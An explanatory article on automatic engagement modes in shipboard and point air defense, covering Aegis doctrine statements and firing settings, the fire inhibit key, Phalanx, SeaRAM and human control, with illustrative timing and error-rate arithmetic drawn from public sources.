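# Automatic engagement modes in shipboard and point air defense: Aegis doctrine, Phalanx, SeaRAM and Iron Dome

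## Why do ships and defended sites have weapons that can fire by themselves?

In an automatic engagement mode, a weapon system fires at targets that meet preset conditions, without a separate human order for each shot. Navies adopted these modes mainly to defend against anti-ship missiles, which can hit a ship so soon after being detected that the crew has no time to discuss them. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a single ship at very short range, entered service on the carrier USS America in 1980, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*. Automatic modes also exist in Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers; in SeaRAM, which puts a missile launcher on the Phalanx mount; and in the Ship Self-Defense System, which links the sensors and short-range weapons of US aircraft carriers and amphibious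 ships. On land, Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets, and its computers do much of the same work.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites estimates that 89 states operate air defense systems of some kind, and that the ships of more than 45 states carry about 2,000 close-in weapons, the class that includes Phalanx.

Navies developed weapons that can fire by themselves because they had lost ships to missiles. In 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying Soviet missiles. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) adds HMS Sheffield, which Britain lost off the Falklands in 1982, and USS Stark, which a missile attack nearly sank in the Persian Gulf in 1987. The paper, published in the journal of the laboratory that developed the concept behind the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), concludes from the Stark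 attack that a ship needs an instant response even when its country is not at war. This conclusion is contentious because in peacetime most of what a ship's radar picks up is harmless.

### The steps of an engagement

An air defense crew and its computers have to detect an object, track it, identify it, assign a weapon to it, fire, and assess the result. When there are several targets at once, these steps overlap.

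Computers now do nearly all of the detecting and tracking. In the Second World War, gunners followed aircraft by hand. Today a computer groups radar returns that seem to come from one object into a numbered track. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) defines a track as all the information the combat system has about an object: its position and velocity, its class (aircraft, cruise missile, debris), its type, and where possible whether it is a friend or a foe. Tracking can go wrong when targets fly close together, because the computer may attach a return to the wrong track. Software that smooths the returns heavily also predicts the path of a turning target poorly, though it predicts straight flight well.

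Identification is harder because an attacking missile, an airliner and falling debris all produce tracks. Either a person or a computer may identify a track, using evidence that includes its speed, height, course, place of origin and response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. A computer applies what the Navy calls doctrine, which Bath describes as a collection of rules that define how the combat system responds to sensor information. In a night action that Whitely invents as an example, an aircraft leaves a dense stream of commercial traffic, and its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile". It becomes "positive hostile" only when missiles separate from it.

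The computer then calculates which weapons can reach the target and where they would meet it, and selects which to use, though a person can make or overrule that choice. An automatic engagement mode changes the next step, firing. Someone normally has to order or approve the shot, but when the mode is on, the system can fire without that step once the track matches preset conditions. Even a person who approves a shot relies on a track, and often an identification, that a computer produced. Afterwards the sensors show whether the target is still flying, and the crew or the computer decides whether to shoot again.

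Phalanx is a single mount that, according to FAS, searches for targets, tracks them, evaluates the threat, fires and assesses the kill without help from the ship's other systems, though a crew member can override it.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until they approve the shot, and "on the loop" if the system fires by itself while they watch and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these terms to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons.

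Usage is looser than that. Bode and Watts distinguish five levels of control:

1. A person deliberates about a specific target.
2. A person picks from a list that a program suggests.
3. A person approves a target that the program selected.
4. A person has a limited time to veto the program's choice.
5. The program attacks with no human involvement.

They class a person's approval of a program's choice as *on* the loop, and argue that at machine speed it becomes, in practice, a veto with a time limit. They have a point that a person can check very little in a few seconds. But if the person does nothing, a system that needs approval holds fire, while one that the person can only veto shoots.

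Officials also use the terms loosely. In June 2026 a Pentagon official claimed that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions (Bloomberg, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). For a gun in an automatic mode, that is true only if the critical decision is switching the mode on.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts from this review operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they target objects rather than people. A saturation attack has more simultaneous threats than a crew can handle one by one. The military must still test the exempt systems and train their operators. A White House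 memorandum of 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may change.

Systems can also differ in who changes the mode. In the Ship Self-Defense System, as Whitely describes it, operators enter the conditions for semi-automatic and automatic engagement before any attack. In the invented night action, the tactical action officers, who fight each ship on the captain's behalf, had done so earlier in the evening. A different kind of system would switch itself from approval to automatic fire when it determined that the situation had become too fast for people. The two can look alike from outside. If an officer enters a rule to fire automatically at any hostile missile inside a certain range, the ship's behavior changes abruptly when a missile comes within that range, even though an officer chose that range beforehand. The Pentagon's directive assumes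 that people control the mode in this way, and it calls for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions.

### How much time is there?

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the earth curves away beneath them, so a ship's own radar normally cannot detect a missile that skims the waves until it comes over the horizon. A standard approximation gives the distance in kilometers:

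horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in meters

For a radar 15 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, the distance is 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 km. Doubling the radar's height to 30 m adds less than 7 km. The figure is only a guide because weather can lengthen or shorten the distance. Near the shore, echoes from land also make a small missile harder to pick out.

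The table shows what a defender can do within those 25 km. It assumes that the defending missile averages 900 m/s from launch (a round number chosen for illustration) and that the gun reaches 2 km. FAS lists the real range of Phalanx as classified.

| | Attacker at 300 m/s | Attacker at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 84 s | 28 s |
| First intercept if launch takes 10 s | 16.6 km out | 8.1 km out |
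| First intercept if launch takes 20 s | 14.4 km out | 3.6 km out |
| Time inside gun range | 7 s | 2 s |

A ten-second delay matters little against the slower missile, but the faster one covers more than half of the remaining distance in that time, and the defender probably loses the chance of a second shot. In an engineering textbook on missile defense, Boord and Hoffman calculate that a missile at Mach 1 covers 3.43 km while a defender takes ten seconds to react. Whitely calls reaction time the critical driver in defending a ship against the most advanced threats. Ousborne (1993), also in the laboratory's journal, judged more automation essential to shorten reaction time, with command personnel directing and monitoring the whole process.

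Rich Calabrese, who runs surface navy systems at Lockheed Martin, goes further in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*. He claims that there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop", and that people should work by negation, meaning that the action goes ahead unless they object. Lockheed Martin makes Aegis, so it has an interest in this claim. The timing supports him for a fast sea-skimming missile. It is less clear for a single slow one, since a crew could approve the target at 15 km and leave the gun to fire when the missile comes within range. The crew would then have made its decision before the missile's seven seconds inside gun range began. They would have to decide during those seconds if they noticed the missile late or had been counting on another weapon that missed.

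An airliner at 10,000 m, by contrast, comes over the same radar's horizon more than 400 km away and, at 250 m/s, takes nearly half an hour to arrive. Real radars may not reach that far, and an aircraft that has just taken off nearby gives much less warning. Even so, the shortage of time supports automatic fire mainly against low, fast objects that appear late, and gives little support for firing automatically at everything that flies.

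Defended sites on land face a similar problem. A rocket or mortar shell climbs above the horizon soon after launch, so radar can detect it early, but its whole flight may last only tens of seconds.

### Several missiles and several layers

Suppose five missiles come over the horizon together, 25 km away, and an officer needs ten seconds to decide on each one. If the missiles fly at 300 m/s, the officer finishes the fifth decision when they are still 10 km away. At 900 m/s, they hit before the officer finishes the third. The officer could approve all five as a group, which is faster but gives each missile less individual scrutiny.

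Equipment is also limited. Many of the Navy's missiles need a shipboard radar, called an illuminator, to light up the target in the last part of the flight. According to The War Zone, a Ticonderoga-class cruiser has four illuminators and an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has three, so the computer has to schedule them among the targets. Newer missiles with their own radar seekers ease this limit. Near land, according to Hyer (1995), all of this can coincide with short warning, difficult identification and restrictive rules of engagement.

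Navies defend their ships in layers. An Aegis ship's outermost weapon against aircraft and cruise missiles is the SM-6 missile, which can hit targets beyond the ship's own horizon if another ship or aircraft supplies the tracking data. The SM-2 and the shorter-range Evolved Sea Sparrow cover targets inside the horizon, and close-in weapons are the last layer. Jamming and decoys, which the Navy calls soft kill, work alongside the missiles and guns. Carriers and amphibious ships mostly have only the inner layers and depend on their escorts for the rest.

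Bath gives a simplified formula for what layers are worth. Let P be the chance that one layer destroys one attacker, L the number of layers and N the number of attackers. Then:

chance of destroying the whole raid = [1 − (1 − P)^L]^N

The inner term, (1 − P)^L, is the chance that a given attacker survives every layer. If P = 0.7 and there are five attackers, one layer stops the whole raid 17% of the time, two layers 62%, and three layers 87%. A single layer would need an above 97% chance of destroying each attacker to do as well as three.

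Under the same formula, the odds fall from 87% to 62% if the ship loses one of its three chances to shoot while waiting for approval. The actual drop could be larger or smaller, because the formula assumes that each layer fails independently of the others. Bath considers that assumption more plausible when the layers use different technologies. It does not hold for layers that share a track, because if the ship's main sensors never form one, none of the weapons that rely on those sensors can fire. Phalanx has its own radars, which partly protects the ship against that failure.

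### Two ways to be wrong

A defense can fire at something it should have left alone, such as a friendly aircraft or an airliner, or fail to fire at an attacker. People and automatic modes both make these errors, and the causes overlap. The Pentagon's list of what can go wrong with autonomy in weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes, includes human error, software errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

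With the same sensors and the same time, a rule that demands more proof of hostility usually spares more airliners but lets more missiles through. How much proof to demand depends on how much of the traffic is hostile. Suppose a rule never misses an attacker but wrongly fires at one harmless track in 1,000. In a busy peacetime strait with 1,000 harmless tracks for every attacker, half of its firings would be mistakes. In a war zone that airliners avoid, with one harmless track per attacker, about one firing in 1,000 would be a mistake. Switching the automatic mode off in the strait prevents its mistakes, though the crew may still make its own, and leaves the crew to recognize the one real attacker in what may be only 28 seconds.

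## How do Aegis doctrine statements work?

The crew of an Aegis ship writes many of the rules that its combat system follows. Each rule, called a doctrine statement, has the system take a certain action if a track meets certain conditions. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) lists what those conditions can cover: the track's position (range, bearing, altitude), its motion (course, speed, whether it is inbound, how close it will pass), its identity, its IFF reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. Montgomery, a Navy commander writing at the Naval War College, took the list from a 1987 article, so newer versions of Aegis may test more.

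Chapter 10 of Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes in detail what these rules can make the weapons do. Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis school at Dahlgren, Virginia, where he interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, and watched a crew fire simulated missiles.

### What the computer does with a rule

Aegis has nine main elements, according to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text. The SPY-1 radar finds and follows objects, the Command and Decision computer (C&D) applies the crew's rules to the resulting tracks, and the Weapons Control System manages the weapons. The other elements include the launcher, the missiles, the displays, and equipment for testing and training. Crews use doctrine statements to control the programs of the radar, C&D, and the Weapons Control System.

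Doctrine covers more than firing. Montgomery describes crews using it to concentrate the radar on sectors where they expect threats, and other rules help assign identities. A mistake in an identification rule can therefore lead the ship to fire at the wrong target even if the weapons rule is sound.

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, describes doctrine as manual input that adjusts and selects the system's automated reactions. According to Scharre, crews begin preparing doctrine months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves the result. A destroyer in the western Pacific might carry different rules from one in the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. Montgomery says crews should update the rules when the ship moves to another region.

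Scharre contrasts Aegis with the Army's land-based Patriot system as it was in 2003. Patriot crews chose among a handful of modes whose rules the designers had written years earlier. An Aegis captain can fit the rules to the place and the mission, but this means a ship may go to sea with a combination of rules that only its own crew has tested.

### The four settings

Aegis has four settings for firing. Manual gives humans the most control, and the crew adds automation by activating one of three types of weapons doctrine. The table follows Scharre's description. A firing solution is the calculations needed for a weapon to hit a moving target, such as when to launch and where the weapon will meet the target.

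| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Follows the track and displays it | Choose the target, work through the firing solution, order the shot and press the button |
| Semi-Auto | Also prepares part of the firing solution | Finish the preparation, decide to fire and press the button |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the weapon fires |
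| Auto-Special | Prepares the engagement and fires at any track that meets the conditions | Nothing, though a person can step in to stop it |

The names are misleading, because in Auto SM, as in Semi-Auto, the crew still decides whether to fire. The two settings differ in how much work the computer does before that decision, though Scharre does not list which steps Auto SM adds to Semi-Auto.

If an incoming missile meets the conditions of an active rule while everyone in the combat information center is busy with something else, the ship fires in Auto-Special but launches nothing in Semi-Auto or Auto SM.

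The settings may have changed since Scharre described them. The Navy issues Aegis software in versions called baselines, and different ships run different ones. A Navy research notice from December 2024, posted online as HigherGov's *Aegis System Track Manager/Track Server*, describes in some detail how the current Command and Decision element handles tracks, but it does not cover the firing settings. Montgomery, writing a year after Scharre, describes the same basic choice between a system that needs an operator's permission to fire and one that fires under supervision. The names and the exact division into four settings are known largely from Scharre's reporting.

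### The fire inhibit switch

Whatever the setting, no weapon can launch until someone turns the key in the fire inhibit switch (FIS), which is a hardware switch. Inserting the key turns on a red light, and the weapons stay disabled. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and enables the weapons. When the light is red or the key is removed, Galluch told Scharre, "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick". Because the switch works at the hardware level, a badly written rule or a software fault should not be able to bypass it.

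Sources differ on how much of the ship's armament the key covers. Scharre writes that none of the ship's weapons can fire unless the key is in place. Montgomery describes a switch that enables and disables the vertical launching system, the block of cells in the deck that holds the ship's missiles. If she is right, the key may not stop a self-contained gun such as Phalanx. Her paper cites Scharre on the switch, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

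When Auto-Special is active and the key is at green, C&D can fire by itself and the crew can only stop it. If the key is at red, a person is still in the loop, because no missile leaves until an officer turns the key. Turning it while a matching track is on the screen amounts to ordering the shot. Montgomery similarly argues that the Navy has put a deliberate human break before firing, partly through the switch and partly through the way crews write their rules.

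She considers this break increasingly dangerous. Her paper opens with an invented attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea. The key is off, Aegis needs an operator's permission to fire, and the crew sounds the alarm when missiles flying at Mach 3 are less than five seconds away. The missiles destroy the ship. At roughly 1,000 m/s, a missile that came over a 25 km horizon would have been in view for about 20 seconds before the alarm. Auto-Special could have used those 20 seconds, but only with the key at green, so a captain who wants automatic fire has to accept a live launcher as well as an active rule.

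A hardware switch can block a launch that a computer starts by mistake, but it offers little protection when the crew mistakenly believes that an attack is real. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes an accident with a launcher that had its own arm/inhibit switches. An operator told a sailor that the event was "real world", the sailor did not check with the tactical action officer, and the crew began arming the launcher.

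### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Galluch played the captain in the demonstration, and Aegis-qualified sailors sat at the terminals they would use on a ship. The first shot was in Manual. The sailors put a simulated track on the screen, and Galluch ordered them to target it. Three sailors worked through the firing solution, reporting each step as they finished it. Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to turn the key to green, then gave the order to fire, and a sailor pressed the button. By Scharre's watch, the whole process took well under a minute. The officer then turned the key back to red.

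In Semi-Auto, C&D prepared part of the firing solution, and the time to fire fell by more than half. The crew then fired a shot in Auto SM, but Scharre doesn't say how long it took.

Auto-Special came next, with the rule active and the key at red. A simulated threat appeared and nothing launched. Galluch ordered the key turned to green, and Scharre writes that "only a handful of heartbeats" passed before a sailor announced the launch. In the last run, Galluch let C&D fire and then told the crew to abort. They pushed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile disappeared from the radar picture.

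Exact times would be more useful than these impressions, but some assumed ones can show what the difference is worth. Let a shot take 50 seconds in Manual, 20 in Semi-Auto and 5 in Auto-Special. A sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s takes 84 seconds to arrive from a 25 km horizon. If the crew prepares one shot after another, then:

number of shots = time available ÷ time per shot, rounded down

The crew gets one shot in Manual (84 ÷ 50 = 1.68) and four in Semi-Auto (84 ÷ 20 = 4.2). The table adds Auto-Special and an attacker at 900 m/s, which arrives in 28 seconds. The defending missile still averages 900 m/s.

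| | Manual (50 s) | Semi-Auto (20 s) | Auto-Special (5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots before a 300 m/s attacker arrives | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Distance of the first intercept | 7.7 km | 14.4 km | 17.8 km |
| Shots before a 900 m/s attacker arrives | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Distance of the first intercept | none | 3.6 km | 10.4 km |

Four shots is an optimistic count for Semi-Auto. The fourth would launch when the slower attacker is 1.2 km away and would meet it less than 1 km from the ship, if the defending missile could turn toward it in time. Crews may also want to see whether one shot has hit before they prepare another against the same attacker. With that delay, Semi-Auto allows two useful shots and Manual still allows one. If each shot has a 70% chance of success, independently of the others, the second raises the chance of stopping the attacker from 70% to 91%.

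On these numbers, most of the gain against a single slow missile comes from Semi-Auto, in which a person still decides whether to fire. The case for Auto-Special is much stronger against the fast missile, because Semi-Auto allows only one late shot and Manual allows none.

A real engagement could go faster or slower than this. Crews can work on several targets at once or fire two missiles at the same one. But the sailors at Dahlgren knew that a shot was coming, and Galluch told them which track to target, so they didn't have to wonder whether it was an airliner. The times mostly measure how fast a crew can carry out a decision, and resolving doubts before that decision can take much longer.

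Scharre noticed that the tactical action officer kept a hand on the key even in Auto-Special and turned it back to red after the launch. He concluded that the sailors did not trust the automation, and he took this as a sign of good control. His reading is fair for a few staged shots at one target each. In a large attack, returning the key to red after every launch would limit Auto-Special to the speed at which the officer could turn the key, losing much of its benefit.

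### Different rules for different threats

A ship can use different settings for different threats. Scharre gives the example of a crew that uses Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, because the missiles may give less warning.

Crews also group their rules into packages. Galluch said that they can switch on all of their statements with one push of a button, switch on some of them, or bring them up individually, and that activating rules they have already built and tested takes seconds. The packages fall into two broad categories:

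- Non-saturation doctrine is for situations in which the crew has time to evaluate each possible threat.
- Saturation doctrine is for saturation attacks.

Galluch's saturation package would activate everything at once in what he called a "kill or be killed" situation, and Auto-Special is used in this situation. But the two categories describe the ship's situation, not the setting, so a saturation package can hold Auto SM rules for some threats and Auto-Special rules for others.

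A crew can fire manually in under a minute, and Galluch thinks this works for one or two missiles. But only ten or twelve people are on watch, and when cruise missiles arrive from several directions, they may already be controlling fighters, fighting small boats with the ship's guns and launching a helicopter. They could overlook a missile. The stopwatch timings at Dahlgren could not measure this risk because the crew there had nothing else to do.

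The arithmetic above gives a rough test for saturation. An attack saturates the crew when:

number of attackers × time per shot > time available

Two missiles that come over the horizon together at 300 m/s are enough to saturate a crew in Manual (2 × 50 = 100 seconds, against 84 available). It takes five in Semi-Auto and seventeen in Auto-Special. In practice the limits are lower, because the last few shots come too late to help. An Aegis ship could also run short of illuminator radars long before the seventeenth missile.

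Someone still has to recognize that the attack is too big and activate the package. Suppose an officer needs ten seconds to recognize this and five more to press the button and turn the key. Against missiles at 900 m/s, that leaves 13 of the 28 seconds, enough for two launches at five seconds each. If the package had been active with the key at green from the start, there would have been time for five launches. One-push activation helps a great deal if the crew sees the attack building up, but much less if the first sign is a missile on the horizon.

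### A worked example

The Navy does not publish the doctrine statements its ships use. The following example is invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

**If** a track in the air meets all of these conditions:

- its identity is "unknown" or "hostile"
- its speed is above 150 m/s
- its altitude is below 500 m
- its range is less than 20 km
- its heading will bring it within 3 km of the ship

**then** engage it in Auto-Special.

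Suppose three tracks appear while the rule is active and the key is at green. The first is a cruise missile. The second is an airliner passing overhead, which answers the IFF query with a civilian code. The third is a friendly US Navy jet on its way to land on a nearby carrier, but it is labeled "unknown" because its IFF reply is missing.

| Condition | Cruise missile | Airliner | Friendly jet without an IFF reply |
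|---|---|---|---|
| Identity unknown or hostile | Unknown: met | Assumed friendly: not met | Unknown: met |
| Speed above 150 m/s | 290 m/s: met | 250 m/s: met | 180 m/s: met |
| Altitude below 500 m | 5 m: met | 10,000 m: not met | 300 m: met |
| Range under 20 km | 18 km: met | 18 km: met | 15 km: met |
| Will pass within 3 km | Met | Met | Met |
| Result | Fires | Holds fire | Fires |

The rule gives the right result for the cruise missile and the airliner, but the computer, applying it correctly, also fires at the friendly jet. A defending missile at 900 m/s would reach the jet in about 14 seconds. In that time someone would have to notice the launch, recognize that the target is friendly and press the abort button, which took a few seconds to work in the Dahlgren simulation.

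The weak point is the identity condition. A cruise missile sends no friendly reply, but a friendly jet with a broken transponder may send none either, and the ship may fail to receive a jet's reply or attach it to the right track. All of these tracks meet a condition that tests only for the label "unknown". In December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in an engagement that the ship's captain had ordered. The watch did not know that the ship's IFF system was faulty, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem went beyond the cruisers and existed "across the board".

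A ship can also receive a reply that is then lost inside the combat system. According to the research notice on HigherGov, several programs within C&D keep their own copies of track data, and these copies can come to differ from the main store. The Navy wanted software that would compare track numbers, identities and IFF codes across all of them and correct any mismatch. The notice does not connect such mismatches with any accident. In principle, though, a rule that used an outdated copy could treat a jet as unknown even after the ship had received its reply.

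How often the rule would fire at friendly aircraft depends on how many fly past and how often their replies go missing. Suppose there are 100 friendly approaches for every cruise missile, all of them meet the other four conditions, and 2% of the replies go missing. The rule would then fire at two friendly jets for every missile, so two-thirds of its targets would be friendly. A failure of the ship's own IFF equipment would be worse than occasional faults in single aircraft, because all 100 replies would go missing and every friendly aircraft in the area would be at risk until someone noticed.

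The airliner has more protection because it fails the rule's altitude condition as well as its identity condition, so false identity data alone would not make the rule fire. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts such an identity error on USS Vincennes in 1988, when an operator attached a military IFF reply from an aircraft on the ground to the track of an airliner that had just taken off. A crew that removed the altitude limit, perhaps to catch missiles that dive from high up, would leave the airliner protected only by its identity label.

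Can the crew repair the rule? Each obvious change spares the jet but opens a gap somewhere else:

- If the rule required the label "hostile", it would hold fire at the jet. It would also hold fire at the cruise missile, which is still "unknown", until a person or another rule changed the label.
- With an altitude limit of 50 m, the rule would still catch the sea-skimming missile but would miss one that approached at 100 m.
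- With a minimum speed of 220 m/s, it would ignore the jet along with any slower missile.
- The crew could exclude the corridor that jets use to return to the carrier. An attacker that came in through the same corridor would then face no automatic fire.

Splitting the rule in two looks better than any of these. The crew could keep Auto-Special for tracks below 50 m and use Auto SM for those between 50 and 500 m. By the time the jet descended below 50 m to land, it would normally have slowed well below 150 m/s, so the Auto-Special rule would not apply to it. At 300 m, a person would have to approve the shot. This helps only if that person has information the rule does not use, such as the carrier's landing schedule or a radio call from the pilot. Otherwise, they would see only a fast, low, unidentified track coming toward the ship, which is the rule's basis for firing.

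### Testing the rules with the key at red

Crews can find some of these faults before they cause harm. Scharre reports that when a ship arrives in its area of operations, the crew first tests its weapons doctrine against the local environment. The crew activates the rules with the FIS at red, so that nothing can launch, and checks whether any ordinary traffic would have made the ship fire. If the example rule matched helicopters on a regular route or a training flight, the crew could rewrite it without having endangered anyone.

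A test in which a rule picks out no harmless tracks is limited evidence that the rule is safe. If a rule would wrongly fire at one harmless track in 1,000, the chance that it picks out none of 300 harmless tracks during a test is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The crew would need to watch about 3,000 harmless tracks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, assuming the tracks are independent. Regular flights on the same route are not independent, so 3,000 of them would provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tracks.

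The test would probably not reveal the problem with the friendly jet in the example. While its IFF is working, the jet is labeled friendly and the rule ignores it, so the fault shows up only if a reply goes missing during the test. A crew could test for this fault deliberately by asking a pilot to switch off the transponder while the key is at red. The crew also needs simulated attackers to find the kinds that the rules would miss, since live traffic normally includes no attackers.

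The number of rules also makes them hard to test. With 12 statements, there are 66 pairs that might interact and 4,095 combinations that a crew could have active at one time, too many to test at sea. Grouping the rules makes testing manageable because the crew can test only the package it expects to use. Galluch said that his crews had examined how the rules in their saturation package overlapped and what the combined effect would be.

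The officers and operators from Aegis ships whom Montgomery interviewed did not trust the system enough to let it fire under human supervision alone. She attributes much of this distrust to a poor understanding of how doctrine statements interact. For this point she cites only one interview, with Commander Joe McGettigan, who had taught air defense at the Navy's school for surface officers and served as combat systems officer on an Aegis destroyer. The operators also worried about the radar, because turbulent air and echoes from a coastline can create false contacts or hide real ones. The error rate is classified.

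A few interviews cannot show how common these doubts are in the fleet. They also do not necessarily contradict Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training and had served on three Aegis ships before he commanded one. A captain with that background may well understand how a package of rules will behave, even if many of the people at the consoles do not. The package's reliability also depends on the crew's discipline in using it. If someone switches off one statement or adds a new one during a fight, the ship is running a combination that the crew may never have tested.

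## How do Phalanx, SeaRAM and the Ship Self-Defense System fire automatically?

Phalanx crews have fewer choices than Aegis crews. The gun's computer program determines which targets are threats, and the crew mainly chooses between two modes. In automatic mode, the mount carries out the whole engagement by itself. In manual mode, it does the same work up to firing, then recommends that the operator fire, and the operator must do so for the gun to shoot.

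### The Phalanx firing cycle

FAS and NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, describe the steps of an automatic engagement:

1. A search radar scans around the ship. Since the Block 1 version of 1988, it has covered everything from the horizon to straight overhead.
2. The computer evaluates the tracks and ranks the threats.
3. A tracking radar follows the chosen target and supplies the data for aiming.
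4. The gun fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, depending on the version and the setting.
5. The mount tracks its own rounds as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim to bring the two together.
6. The computer assesses whether the target is destroyed, ceases fire and turns to the next threat.

FAS does not list the conditions that make a track a threat. Radars measure where an object is and how it moves, so the test presumably uses its speed, its heading and how close it will pass. If the target flies straight, then:

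passing distance = range × sin(angle between its course and the direct line to the ship)

At 9.1 km, a target whose course is 5° off the direct line to the ship will pass about 790 m away, and one that is 1° off will pass about 160 m away. This test can miss a weaving missile, which points away from the ship part of the time. It can also mistake a friendly jet for a threat if the jet flies directly toward an escort while returning to a carrier beyond it.

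According to NavWeaps, Phalanx Block 1 in automatic control ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 m and engages at 3,600 m. The site also lists a maximum effective range of 1,490 m. The rounds' flight time may explain part of the gap. If they average 900 m/s, rounds fired at a 900 m/s missile 3.6 km away will meet it two seconds later at 1.8 km, fairly close to the effective range. They would meet a 300 m/s missile at 2.7 km, where presumably more of them would miss.

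These distances give the following times:

| Stage of the attack | Attacker at 300 m/s | Attacker at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From ranking (9.1 km) to opening fire (3.6 km) | 18 s | 6 s |
| From opening fire to effective range (1.5 km) | 7 s | 2 s |
| From effective range to the ship | 5 s | 2 s |

A full Phalanx magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts 21 seconds at the higher rate of fire, enough for fifteen bursts of 100 rounds. If each of six attackers took two bursts, three bursts would be left. Reloading takes just under five minutes, according to NavWeaps, so a gun that wasted bursts on harmless targets could be empty when a missile arrived. To save ammunition, Block 1 adjusts burst length to the type of target.

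### What the operator can stop

Phalanx has a local control panel and a remote one in the combat information center. Early mounts had a crew of three, according to NavWeaps, while later ones may have one person at a monitoring station. An override lets the operator break off an engagement.

In automatic mode, an operator who is watching from the start may have 18 seconds to intervene after the system ranks a slow missile and before it fires the first shot. An operator who reacts to the sound of the gun is probably too late to stop the first burst, because the gun fires 100 rounds in 1.3 seconds. They can still use the override to prevent the next burst.

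It is safer to hold fire in advance, so an operator who expects a friendly aircraft can put the mount in manual, where the gun fires only if they fire it. But they then also have to fire it themselves if a missile appears. Against a 900 m/s missile, a two-second hesitation uses up nearly all the time between opening fire and effective range.

Systems outside the mount can also change its mode. According to FAS, the ship's command system controls the sensors, modes and doctrine of one later version of Phalanx during integrated operations. The crew's settings in the wider combat system then matter as much as those at the gun's own panels.

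### What Phalanx knows about identity

The equipment lists published by FAS and the gun's manufacturer include a search radar, a tracking radar and a camera, but no IFF equipment. The manufacturer's list is in General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a sales brochure that calls the mount's functions "completely autonomous". Some versions may have IFF, but the lists suggest that a mount working alone cannot check electronically whether an aircraft is friendly. It would have to distinguish friendly aircraft from threats by their movement, and the friendly jet in the Aegis example moved much like a missile.

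A ship's other systems receive IFF replies, and a person in the combat information center may know that a tracked aircraft is friendly. This protects the aircraft only if the information reaches the gun or its operator in time.

Block 1B, the current version, adds a heat-sensing camera on the side of the mount. According to the U.S. Navy, the camera allows Phalanx to engage small boats, helicopters and drones. A video tracker helps keep the target in view. The new control stations let operators visually track and identify targets before engaging them, according to *Last line of defense*, a page from RTX, which makes Phalanx.

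The camera is most useful against slow targets because the operator has time to study the picture. A boat at 20 m/s takes three minutes to cover the last 3.6 km and a helicopter at 60 m/s takes one minute, but a missile at 300 m/s takes 12 seconds. The picture may show that an object is a helicopter but not whose it is.

### SeaRAM

SeaRAM replaces the Phalanx gun with a launcher for eleven Rolling Airframe Missiles (RAM), small guided missiles for short-range defense. According to the U.S. Navy's *SeaRAM Close-In Weapon System (CIWS) Anti-Ship Missile Defense System* (2021), it keeps Phalanx Block 1B's radar, camera, and ability to evaluate threats and assign the weapon. Any weakness in how Phalanx identifies targets therefore probably carries over to SeaRAM.

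The Navy has put SeaRAM on Littoral Combat Ships and some Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *SeaRAM Anti-Ship Missile Defense System* mentions four based abroad. The destroyers also have Aegis, so their crews manage SeaRAM, a self-contained weapon, alongside the Aegis doctrine statements that govern the larger missiles.

SeaRAM's range is classified. The Alliance, an advocacy group, estimates about 9 km, while the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gave RAM's best intercept range as 0.8 to 5 km, with flight times of 3 to 10 seconds. RAM leaves its launcher on a flat path, which saves seconds compared with missiles that first climb out of a vertical launcher, as Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* points out.

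A longer-range weapon has to launch earlier. To hit a 300 m/s attacker at 5 km after a ten-second flight, RAM must launch when the attacker is 8 km away. If SeaRAM ranks threats at 9.1 km, as the older Phalanx does, the operator has about 4 seconds to stop the launch. For a 900 m/s attacker, RAM would have to launch at 14 km, before the mount had ranked the target.

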